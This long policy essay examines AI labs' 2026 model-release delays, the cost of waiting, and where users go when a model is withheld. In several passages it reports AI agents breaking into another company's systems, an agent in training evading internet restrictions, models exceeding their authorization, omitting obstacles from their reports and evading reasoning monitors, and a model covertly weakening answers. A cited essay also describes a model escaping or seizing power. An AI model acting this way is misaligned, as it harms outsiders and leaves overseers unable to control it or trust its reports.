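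Anthropic's policy sets no minimum period for monitoring a released model for harms that develop slowly. In the announcement of its framework, OpenAI commits only to reassessing safeguards "if new evidence emerges" and does not say how long anyone should look for that evidence.

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to an observation period. The company publishes one every three to six months and must include every publicly available model, so it has to keep re-examining each model while it is on offer. If these reports also counted cases of dependence or lost skills, six months would be about long enough to notice a harm that takes 26 weeks to recognise. But Anthropic doesn't have to wait for the next report to release a new model, so a model's successors may already be out by then.

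## What happened when developers delayed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all delayed models while rivals kept releasing theirs, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised to wait regardless of what its rivals do. The table lists the main cases, starting with GPT-2, a text generator from 2019. It leaves out the suspension of Claude Fable 5 because customers already had that model.

| Delay | Length | Stated reason | What people could use meanwhile | What rivals released | Money and market position |
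|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | 38 weeks, in stages | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Smaller versions | A free copy of the full-size model | No product on sale. Microsoft invested $1 billion during the wait |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic, February to June 2026) | 14 to 18 weeks | Skill at hacking | Mythos for selected cyber defenders, other Claude models for everyone | GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | Annualised revenue reportedly above $65 billion by the end of July |
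| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, August 2026) | Two weeks for one kind of training. Effect on the release date unknown | Possible "Critical" skill at hacking | OpenAI's earlier models | Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Fable 5.1 | Annual recurring revenue reportedly near $70 billion by late September |
| Training pause and cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September to November 2026) | Pause of less than 8 weeks. Replacement model 2 to 7 weeks late | Agents and models that exceeded their permissions | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 | New funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Share listing put off to 2027 |
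| Muse (Meta, 2026) | Unclear | Safety and security | Earlier Muse models | Unclear | Unclear |
| Next Claude model (Anthropic, from November 2026) | At least 6 weeks before pretraining. Length of the hold on general releases unclear | Security, alignment, weak misuse filters | Current Claude models | GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, shortly before the announcement | Shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day |

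### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, but at first released only a version with about a twelfth of the full model's parameters. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and send spam. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

Between stages, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse and tested how convincing readers found the model's text, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is the only case in the table in which a developer gave the public a weaker version, watched what people did with it, and only then decided whether to release a stronger one.

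But OpenAI could not keep a model like GPT-2 from the public for the whole delay. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI held back its version for almost eleven more weeks, though anyone could already download a similar one. The case is also weak evidence about the commercial cost of waiting, because OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 and so no customers to lose.

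### Four months with Mythos

Anthropic had far more to lose when it delayed a model release in 2026. By Amodei's account, reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), the company had its first Mythos models in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then it offered them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Ordinary testing would have taken some of that time anyway, so the extra delay was less than four months.

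Anthropic kept releasing other models during the hold. Opus 4.6 came out in early February. Opus 4.7 followed after 70 days, Opus 4.8 after another 42, and Fable 5 after another 12. The gaps between its new best public models shortened, so the hold gave nobody more time to study one before the next came out.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was replying to a critic, Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI, and listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially, so he had a reason to give a high estimate of the loss. On the trend that Epoch AI measured, scores on its index rise by nearly 5 points in four months. However, Anthropic's own staff could presumably use Mythos while the public waited, so the company gave up sales rather than research time.

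In October, about four months after Mythos's general release, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If GLM's developers did not learn from Mythos after that release, Anthropic could have held Mythos back for several more months before attackers had a free model that was nearly as capable. A rival's closed model might have caught up sooner.

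Anthropic grew very fast throughout. Clubic's *It surprised us* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, which means they roughly tripled in three months. The hold covered part of that quarter. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) cites a source who put the run rate above $65 billion at the end of July, seven weeks after the general release.

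### OpenAI and Meta after the break-ins

The next delays followed a series of accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, all disclosed between July and September.

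When OpenAI suspected in August that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking, it paused some reinforcement learning (a stage of training by trial and error) for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September. Its original schedule is not public, so outsiders can't tell how many days the pause delayed the release.

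The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they used tools. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training had resumed by 17 November, after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access.

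OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The company said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after the cancelled model was due.

It is unclear how much this delay helped. OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the one for GPT-6.2. On most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it more often left out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and poor reporting was one of the faults OpenAI had found in GPT-6.1. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Because the card compares GPT-6.2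 with GPT-6, GPT-6.2 may still be much better than the cancelled GPT-6.1.

OpenAI's revenue appears to have grown in these months, but the valuation at which it sought new money fell. The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) appeared in mid-August. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, followed less than seven weeks later. If both are right and measure the same thing, revenue grew by up to 75 per cent between the two reports, and the launch of GPT-6 Astra may account for much of that. The valuation fell from about $1.4 trillion in late September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026), to $1.25 trillion in November. Investors may have worried about the pauses, or about the break-ins that caused them.

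Meta is the hardest case to assess. In August it disclosed that a Muse model had broken into another company during a security test, because a mistaken setting gave the model internet access. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay while implying that AI companies did not need to slow down together. One company's delay supports that view only if it was long enough to deal with the danger, and Meta's may have lasted anywhere from days to months.

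### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

No accident preceded the latest case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that developers must slow down enough to proceed safely. He also describes the measures Anthropic has taken on its own, which some early reports conflated. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a public release. But Amodei says in his own post about the essay, reproduced by Common Dreams, that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

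Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier Claude model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that customers can still use all of the current models. If the delay lasts exactly six weeks, the original start date was 20 November or later, so most of the wait was still to come when Amodei announced it. He said that Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

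Anthropic wants to use the delay to make the model's parameters harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. The company has also built isolated computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These are unusually concrete uses of a delay. But Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continues, so Anthropic is not giving up a full six weeks of progress.

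Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. An estimate from METR supports him. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week pause would forgo about as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have in 2025. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic kept much of the evidence behind it secret for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI, which cites TechCrunch.

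METR's researchers attribute much of the speed-up to help from AI itself, which Anthropic's 14-day rule delays. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research into more capable models. Staff can use it for safety and security work as soon as Anthropic approves it for internal use. The rule is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without people. Diario TI describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and says Amodei admits that 14 days is far less than the 60 to 90 he wants a law to require.

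The rule may disrupt work very little. If the 14 days start when training ends, Anthropic may spend some or all of them deciding whether to approve the model for internal use. Researchers can also keep using the previous model.

As a third measure, Amodei wrote, Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. The company also restricted its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing.

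This pause is hard to see from outside. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause must have begun later or apply only to more capable models. Amodei's essay appeared 21 days after that release, and Anthropic's median interval between new best models is 63 to 70 days. The pause will look different from an ordinary gap only if Anthropic has released nothing better by the second half of January.

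Anthropic's rivals released several models in November. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon within about a week. Neon came out on 18 November, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* pairs the company's new top model with a more efficient one for everyday work. HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化* reports that OpenAI added GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's chat window on 23 November and that some users were testing Grok 4.8. Around the start of December, Amazon unveiled its first open-weight model, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*, and Chinaz' *AI日报* announced Step 5, from the Chinese developer StepFun.

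These companies had prepared their releases before they could have known of Anthropic's delay, so the releases don't show how rivals respond to one. How they respond will become clearer in 2027, when they have had time to change their plans. Amodei hopes the rest of the industry will follow Anthropic's example. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival that is behind would first use the delay to catch up.

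The delay did not scare off Anthropic's investors. The company had listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and its value reached $2 trillion that day before settling at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. On 30 November the shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45. Newly listed shares can move that much for many reasons, and some of the rise may have been a recovery from the earlier fall.

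### Were the waits long enough to reveal slow harms?

Competition doesn't prevent a developer from delaying a model alone, at least for a few weeks or months. Anthropic held Mythos back while OpenAI released two new top models, and OpenAI cancelled an update although Google and Anthropic were about to release theirs. The cases from 2026 do fit quite well with the claim that competition keeps such delays short.

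If a harm takes 26 weeks of use to recognise, every 2026 delay of known length was too short to reveal it. Anthropic's six-week wait before pretraining could lengthen its release interval to 15 or 16 weeks, but only if the whole wait carried over to the release date. Anthropic may also release improved versions of its existing models in the meantime. Fable 5.2 would have to remain the company's best public model until 10 May 2027 to give 26 weeks of public use.

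The companies worried about hacking, theft of the model, misuse and agents that exceed their permissions, and were not looking for slow harms. Cyber defenders used Mythos to find software flaws while it was on hold, and OpenAI's training pauses did not expose anyone to a new model. These were sensible ways to deal with those dangers, but a developer could not use them to learn whether its chatbot made people dependent.

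GPT-2's delay was long enough to detect a harm that takes 26 weeks to recognise, and some members of the public used the model during it. But most people never used GPT-2, and those studying it looked for propaganda and spam rather than effects on its users. OpenAI would also have needed release stages of about six months, rather than about three, to check one version for such a harm before releasing the next.

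A delay can also help by accident. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6 Astra remained its best model for longer, which gave investigators more time to study it.

### Other reasons to delay

Companies may have reasons for a delay that they don't mention. Anthropic was probably short of computing power while it held Mythos back. Amodei said in May that the company had planned capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that demand was growing much faster. A company with too little computing power might sell the model that needs the most of it to only a few customers, regardless of the danger. However, a shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic chose cyber defenders, or why it gave the public version stricter safeguards than the version for vetted organisations.

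A shortage of computing power looks less important in the November decision. Anthropic charged 20 per cent less for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor, which would be odd if it couldn't serve its existing customers, though the new model may also be cheaper to run. Delaying pretraining does free chips for other work. It also moves part of the cost of a large training run from 2026 to 2027, which could suit a company that has just begun to report its results to shareholders. There is no direct evidence that either advantage influenced the decision.

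Share offerings can also discourage delay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. But OpenAI still hoped to list its own shares, and another break-in by one of its models could have damaged that plan more than a delay of a few weeks would have.

Developers may also delay models for publicity. In 2019 some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2's dangers to attract attention. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice once they heard this. If caution attracts staff and customers, waiting harms a developer's business less than it seems to, and more developers can do it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term harm to itself and sometimes does not.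 Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, is harsher. In a post on X that Common Dreams reproduces, he argues that the company "has to be judged on the basis of its actions" because its lobbying contradicts its essays.

Legal risk was probably the main reason OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company, and its own tests had shown that the new model did not reliably stay within its permissions. If the model had caused damage after release, a court would have asked why OpenAI released it. An assistant that does things nobody asked for is also a poor product, so OpenAI may have had enough reason to cancel the model even if it cared little about the public.

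Companies fear lawsuits much less when harms are slow. When an agent breaks into a company's servers, investigators can trace the attack within days. A user who became lonelier over six months while using several models would struggle to prove that any one of them was responsible. The pressures that made companies wait in 2026 may therefore do little to make them wait for evidence of dependence or lost skills.

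### Why the cost of waiting remains unknown

Anthropic's growth in 2026 shows that holding Mythos back for about four months did not ruin the company. Measuring what the delay cost would require knowing how much Anthropic would have earned by releasing Mythos earlier. If a company's revenue triples during a delay but would otherwise have grown to three and a half times its starting level, the delay has cost the company a seventh of the revenue it would have had, even though its accounts show only rapid growth.

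Comparing the company with a rival overstates the cost of a delay, because the rival gains from it. If customers who spend $1 billion a year move from one developer to the other, the first loses $1 billion, but the gap between their annual revenues grows by $2 billion. Other events in these months also make the effect of a delay hard to isolate. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra between its two pauses, and Anthropic changed both its model and its prices shortly before announcing its delay.

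The developers also chose when to wait. Anthropic held Mythos back when it believed it was several months ahead, and OpenAI cancelled a model it considered flawed. Delay probably hurt them less than it would hurt a developer with a good model ready and an equal rival about to release. The public may also never hear about delays that a company chose not to announce, or about those it rejected because it would have lost too much by waiting.

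A developer could estimate the cost of delaying a model much better by randomly dividing similar countries into two groups and releasing the model to one group several months before the other. If customers could not easily get around the restriction, the difference in sales would show how much revenue the delay cost. Researchers could also use the countries still on the old model as a comparison group for harms that develop slowly.

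## Where use goes when a model is withheld

A delay can do harm even when few customers leave, if the ones who leave move to a much more dangerous product. Whether waiting protects people therefore depends on how many users move because of it and how harmful their new model is compared with the one they would otherwise have used.

### The break-even share

Suppose a developer withholds a new model. Of the use the model would have had, a share d goes to a rival's model and the rest stays on the developer's old one. Call the harm done by a given amount of use h_n on the new model, h_o on the old model and h_r on the rival's. Waiting lowers immediate harm if

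d × h_r + (1 − d) × h_o < h_n.

If a million users suffer 4 cases of harm a week on the rival's model, 1 on the old model and 2 on the new one, the left side is 1 + 3d. Waiting then reduces harm only if less than a third of the use moves to the rival. When the rival's model is the most harmful of the three and the old one the least, the break-even share is (h_n − h_o)/(h_r − h_o). If the rival's rate were 11, the break-even share would be a tenth. If it were 2 or less, waiting would not increase harm however much use moved to the rival. If the new model is safer than both of the others, waiting raises immediate harm whatever the share.

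Some customers would have left anyway, so d should include only use that moves because of the wait. The formula also leaves out the reduction in harm when people stop using AI altogether.

What the developer learns during the wait can outweigh a short-term loss. If half of the use in the example moves elsewhere, a million users suffer 2.5 cases a week instead of 2, or 13 extra cases over a 26-week wait. Suppose the wait also gives the developer a 50 per cent chance of finding and fixing a fault it would otherwise have missed, and the fix would cut the new model's rate from 2 to 1. This prevents half a case a week on average, so the new model must be in use for 26 weeks to make up for the 13 extra cases. A developer that replaces its models every eight weeks would have to carry the fix into the next three models. The calculation assumes that the users who left come back. It also leaves out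 anything the developer could have learned by watching the old model while selling the new one.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone until 1 July. Its other models kept working, except Mythos 5, which the order also covered. According to *Grounded*, software that tried to reach Fable 5 received an error message recommending the older Claude Opus 4.8.

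Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, made on the public site GitHub by 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Anthropic's coding tool can record in a pull request which model helped to write it. Fable 5 was listed in 82.3 per cent of these developers' pull requests while it was available and in 0.9 per cent during the suspension, when Opus 4.8 was listed in 74.6 per cent.

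So most of the use appears to have stayed with Anthropic, but these percentages can't show how much went to rivals because they cover only pull requests that credit Claude. If the developers had done half of their work with an OpenAI model, Opus 4.8 could still have had 74.6 per cent of the pull requests that credit Claude. The developers kept working during the suspension. Each opened 5.0 pull requests a day, including those that don't mention Claude, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out.

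Hua's main finding suggests that they had little reason to leave. Fable 5 scored 10.8 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability. But access to it raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3. This measure would miss many improvements, because more than 90 per cent of pull requests were merged anyway, almost all by the developers who wrote them. Still, only 26.9 per cent of the group's pull requests named Fable 5 in the two weeks after it returned. People are unlikely to change supplier over a late upgrade if they barely notice the difference in their daily work.

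Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway through which other companies send requests to models from many developers, so it can see spending on competing models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) gives Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway as 65 per cent in May and 61 per cent in June, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3 to 16.1 per cent. Anthropic's share had also been about 61 per cent in April, before any suspension, so its fall in June may not mean that the suspension moved spending to OpenAI.

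The figures for July allow a rough estimate of d. According to Vercel, Fable 5 took 13.2 per cent of all spending after its return, and Anthropic's total share rose by about 4 points, to 65.1 per cent. If nothing else had changed, Fable 5 would have drawn about 4 of its 13 points from rivals and the other 9 from Anthropic's other models. That would make d about 31 per cent, just below the break-even share in the example.

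This estimate is probably too high. Fable 5 is expensive, so Anthropic's share of spending would rise even if every Fable 5 user had switched from a cheaper Claude model. If the cheaper model cost half as much, the price difference alone would explain more than half of the 4 points. Anthropic's share of text processed fell by 2 points in July. A gateway also makes it easy to change models, so its customers may switch more readily than chatbot subscribers.

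Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses company spending data, reports that 43.5 per cent of American businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. The suspension evidently did not cause customers to leave in large numbers, although a business can keep paying Anthropic while giving most of its work to another company.

Rivals tried to benefit from the suspension. Within a day, the Chinese developer Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and presented the ban as proof that foreign customers could not rely on American models, according to *Investor and Informant* (2026). Daily use of GLM-5.2 on Vercel's gateway grew about fiftyfold between 16 June and the end of the month. But use started from almost nothing, and the model costs about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8, so use might have grown quickly even without the suspension.

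Users also switched models in August, this time by choice. Anthropic had released Opus 5 in late July at about half the price of Fable 5. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that nine in ten teams on the gateway that had been using Fable 5 reduced their use of it, and that more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. A developer that waits may keep most of its users if its current models are good and cheap enough.

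Fable 5's users lost a model they already had, which could make them more likely to try a competitor's model than people waiting for a postponed upgrade. But they had used Fable 5 for only three days, and an error message directed them to another Anthropic model, which could have the opposite effect.

The greatest difference is length, since the data cover 19 days and the wait would last 26 weeks. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026) reports Vercel's finding that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and that models have a half-life of about six weeks. Many of the users who leave a model presumably move to the same developer's next one. In 26 weeks without a next model, rivals would release several of their own. The share of users who leave the developer would probably grow during the wait, so the 19 days of data may be a poor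 guide to the later months.

### Bans that left users with nothing to fall back on

When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, OpenAI blocked the whole service there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared software developers in Italy with others in Europe. In the first version of their study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose. The later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more developers and, according to Hua, found no change in the overall output of experienced ones.

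The Italian study does not measure how many people moved to a rival's chatbot. Its evidence of evasion also applies poorly to a postponed model. Someone in Milan could reach ChatGPT by appearing to be in Paris, but changing their apparent location would not give them access to a model that its developer has not released anywhere.

The best evidence that people move to less careful suppliers comes from the many American states that have passed laws requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), David Lang and colleagues used Google search data to compare each state with such a law to a mix of states without one, weighted to match its earlier trend. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 per cent. Searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by 48.1 per cent, and searches for virtual private networks,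 which hide a visitor's location, rose by 23.6 per cent.

The two sites did not start with the same number of searches, so these percentages don't show what share of users moved. If they had started with the same number, the second site would have gained 94 per cent of the searches the first one lost. If the second had started at half the size of the first, it would have gained 47 per cent. Displacement at either rate would exceed the break-even share of a third. But searches are an imperfect measure of visits, and they don't show whether the person searching is a child.

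Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions, stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025 and gave them interactive stories instead. This case should be especially informative about emotional dependence, one of the reasons for public concern about the product, but there seems to be no published count of how many teenagers moved to another companion app, how many lied about their age and how many simply stopped.

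In all three cases, people lost a kind of product rather than an improvement to it. A user whose chatbot stays the same for six months has much less reason to leave than one whose chatbot disappears, so a postponed upgrade would probably displace fewer users than these bans did.

### Who can find another route

Even a little displacement matters if the people who move are the ones the developer most wanted to stop. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem for AI that can help both attackers and defenders. Withholding here means the developer keeps the model on its own computers and controls who uses it, instead of letting anyone download it. Customers may still have access, so this is milder than keeping the model from the public altogether.

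In Commey's model, each group without access finds an adequate substitute after a random time. It might steal the model, train a copy on its outputs or use a foreign equivalent. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Open release would have added capability only in that case, so on average it adds

q × e^(−λt)

to what the group can do by then, where q is how useful the model is to it.

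Commey sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, and at 0.70 for ordinary defenders, so the attackers take about 13 months on average to find a substitute and the defenders about 17. After a year, 61 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would have one. If the model is equally useful to both (q = 1), releasing it at the start would have added 0.39 to the attackers' capability by then and 0.50 to the defenders', so withholding it holds the defenders back more. But an amateur attacker with no other route has a λ close to zero, and release would add almost the full 1, so withholding works best against the people with the fewest resources.

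Commey chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Commey then compared the policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the model's parameters at once, with safeguards, did best in 43.6 per cent of them. Giving selected defenders early access did best in 31.3 per cent, permanent control in 18.3 per cent and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Permanent control did best in 7.7 per cent of cases with a narrower range and 32.3 per cent with a wider one.

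Unlike Landolt and colleagues' model, Commey's lets attackers find another model during the defenders' head start. If defenders put protection in place at a rate of μ per year, the chance that they do so before attackers find a substitute and before a head start of τ years runs out is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With Commey's μ of 2.5, protection takes almost five months on average. A 26-week head start succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while a 13-day head start, the length Google chose for Gemini 4 Carbon, succeeds 8 per cent of the time. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 72 per cent of the time, because the attackers sometimes act before protection is in place.

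Restrictions can push defenders towards open-weight models. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers. A safeguard on existing models caused this switch, rather than a delayed release, but it is the same displacement that Commey describes.

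Almost everyone who wants a chatbot for company can find another one within minutes. By Commey's reasoning, withholding one would barely delay them. Whether this matters depends on how harmful the substitute is (h_r). Researchers have not measured rates of dependence on competing chatbots in a way that would let anyone fill in the formula.

### How long a wait can keep a capability out of reach

Open-weight models roughly limit how long a developer can keep a capability from people by delaying a release. Commey cites evaluations from July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. On hacking tasks, the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months in 2025.

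A seven-month lag would last longer than a 26-week wait, but a four-month lag would end about two months before the wait did. In the second case, price is unlikely to stop anyone from switching to an open-weight model. The institute estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Equipment can be more of an obstacle. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it, so most people would need a hosting company.

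The institute measured the lag from a closed model's release date. The real limit could be longer if open-weight developers need that model's outputs to catch up, or shorter if a rival's closed model catches up first.

The limit also applies only to keeping a capability away from people. A developer that watches its old model for signs of dependence for 26 weeks can still learn from the last two months, even if an open-weight equivalent of its next model is already available. It then has to weigh what it learns against the harm to users who leave in those months, as in the break-even calculation.

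### Use inside the company

When a developer withholds a model from the public, its own staff may still use the model heavily. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, 15 weeks before it released Fable 5. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends that developers delay a public release only if they also slow development and internal use.

Its author worries mainly about an AI system, or a few people who control one, seizing power. Once a company lets a model automate its research, that model can shape its successor's goals. If those goals are bad, a safety test before the successor's public release may come too late. The successor might behave well only during testing, or outmanoeuvre anyone who wants to stop the release. It might also escape or be stolen.

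While a model is withheld, governments and the public know less about what AI can do, outside safety researchers must study older models, and power concentrates in the company and whoever it chooses to work with. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the US National Security Agency to work on offensive hacking, though he does not say which models they used.

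The break-in at Hugging Face shows that a model can harm outsiders before any customer has used it. According to Commey, OpenAI's investigation found that an internal-only research model running with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible. A longer wait before public release could not have prevented this. Such harm occurs whether or not the company releases the model, so in the break-even calculation it counts against waiting only if waiting leads the company to use the model more or leaves its faults undiscovered for longer.

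Early release has a serious drawback, perhaps its biggest according to the essay. Once a model is public, rivals can use it for their own AI research or train on its outputs. That speeds up the race and shrinks the leader's lead, which may be what allows it to wait at all. Anthropic tried to prevent this by making Fable 5 give weaker answers, without saying so, to people who appeared to be developing advanced AI models. Developers noticed within hours. Within two days, Anthropic apologised and promised to tell users whenever the restriction applied, but it kept the restriction. A developer can therefore release a model and still limit this kind of use, though perhaps not very reliably.

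The author also accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that delaying public release may be a step towards delaying internal use. The essay's conclusion is tentative, and its argument is weaker for slow harms such as dependence or lost skills. These could affect a few thousand employees if the model stays inside the company, compared with a hundred million customers if it is released, so withholding it prevents most of that harm for as long as the wait lasts.

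A minimum interval between releases would widen the gap that worries the author, between the models available to the public and those used by company staff. Just before each release, the public's newest model would be 26 weeks old, while staff might be using one finished months later. A rule could limit this gap by also delaying the use of new models for AI research, as Anthropic does for 14 days. For models that can almost automate AI research, the author would go further and have companies release them to the public before using them for that research. Ordinary users would then reveal some of a model's faults before it helped build a successor, but they would also be the first people harmed by those faults.

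## What drug and aircraft approval shows about waiting periods

People who want the law to require AI testing often point to drugs and aircraft, which companies may not sell until a regulator has approved them. In the United States, a company tests a new drug on volunteers in clinical trials, then sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose staff decide whether the drug is safe and effective. The trials are an observation period, while the FDA's review is closer to a pre-release hold.

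### Harms that trials miss

Most trials that decide a drug's approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. By the rule of three, trials of that size can miss a harm that affects 3 patients in 1,000. Six months is also barely long enough to detect a harm that takes 26 weeks to appear.

In a 2017 study in the medical journal JAMA, Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Healio's *Almost one-third of FDA-approved therapeutics had postmarket safety events* (2017) reports that 71 of the drugs, or 32 per cent, had at least one of three kinds of event: a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) or an FDA announcement of a new risk. Companies withdrew only three drugs. One was Raptiva, a psoriasis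 drug that raised the risk of a rare and fatal brain infection, as KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety* reports.

Among the affected drugs, the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. This probably overstates how long it takes to detect harm, because doctors may suspect a problem well before the FDA acts on it. But doctors and patients mostly report problems voluntarily, so the FDA may never have heard of some harms. If a harm from an AI model took 4.2 years to recognise, OpenAI would release 26 new best models in that time at its median interval of 58 days.

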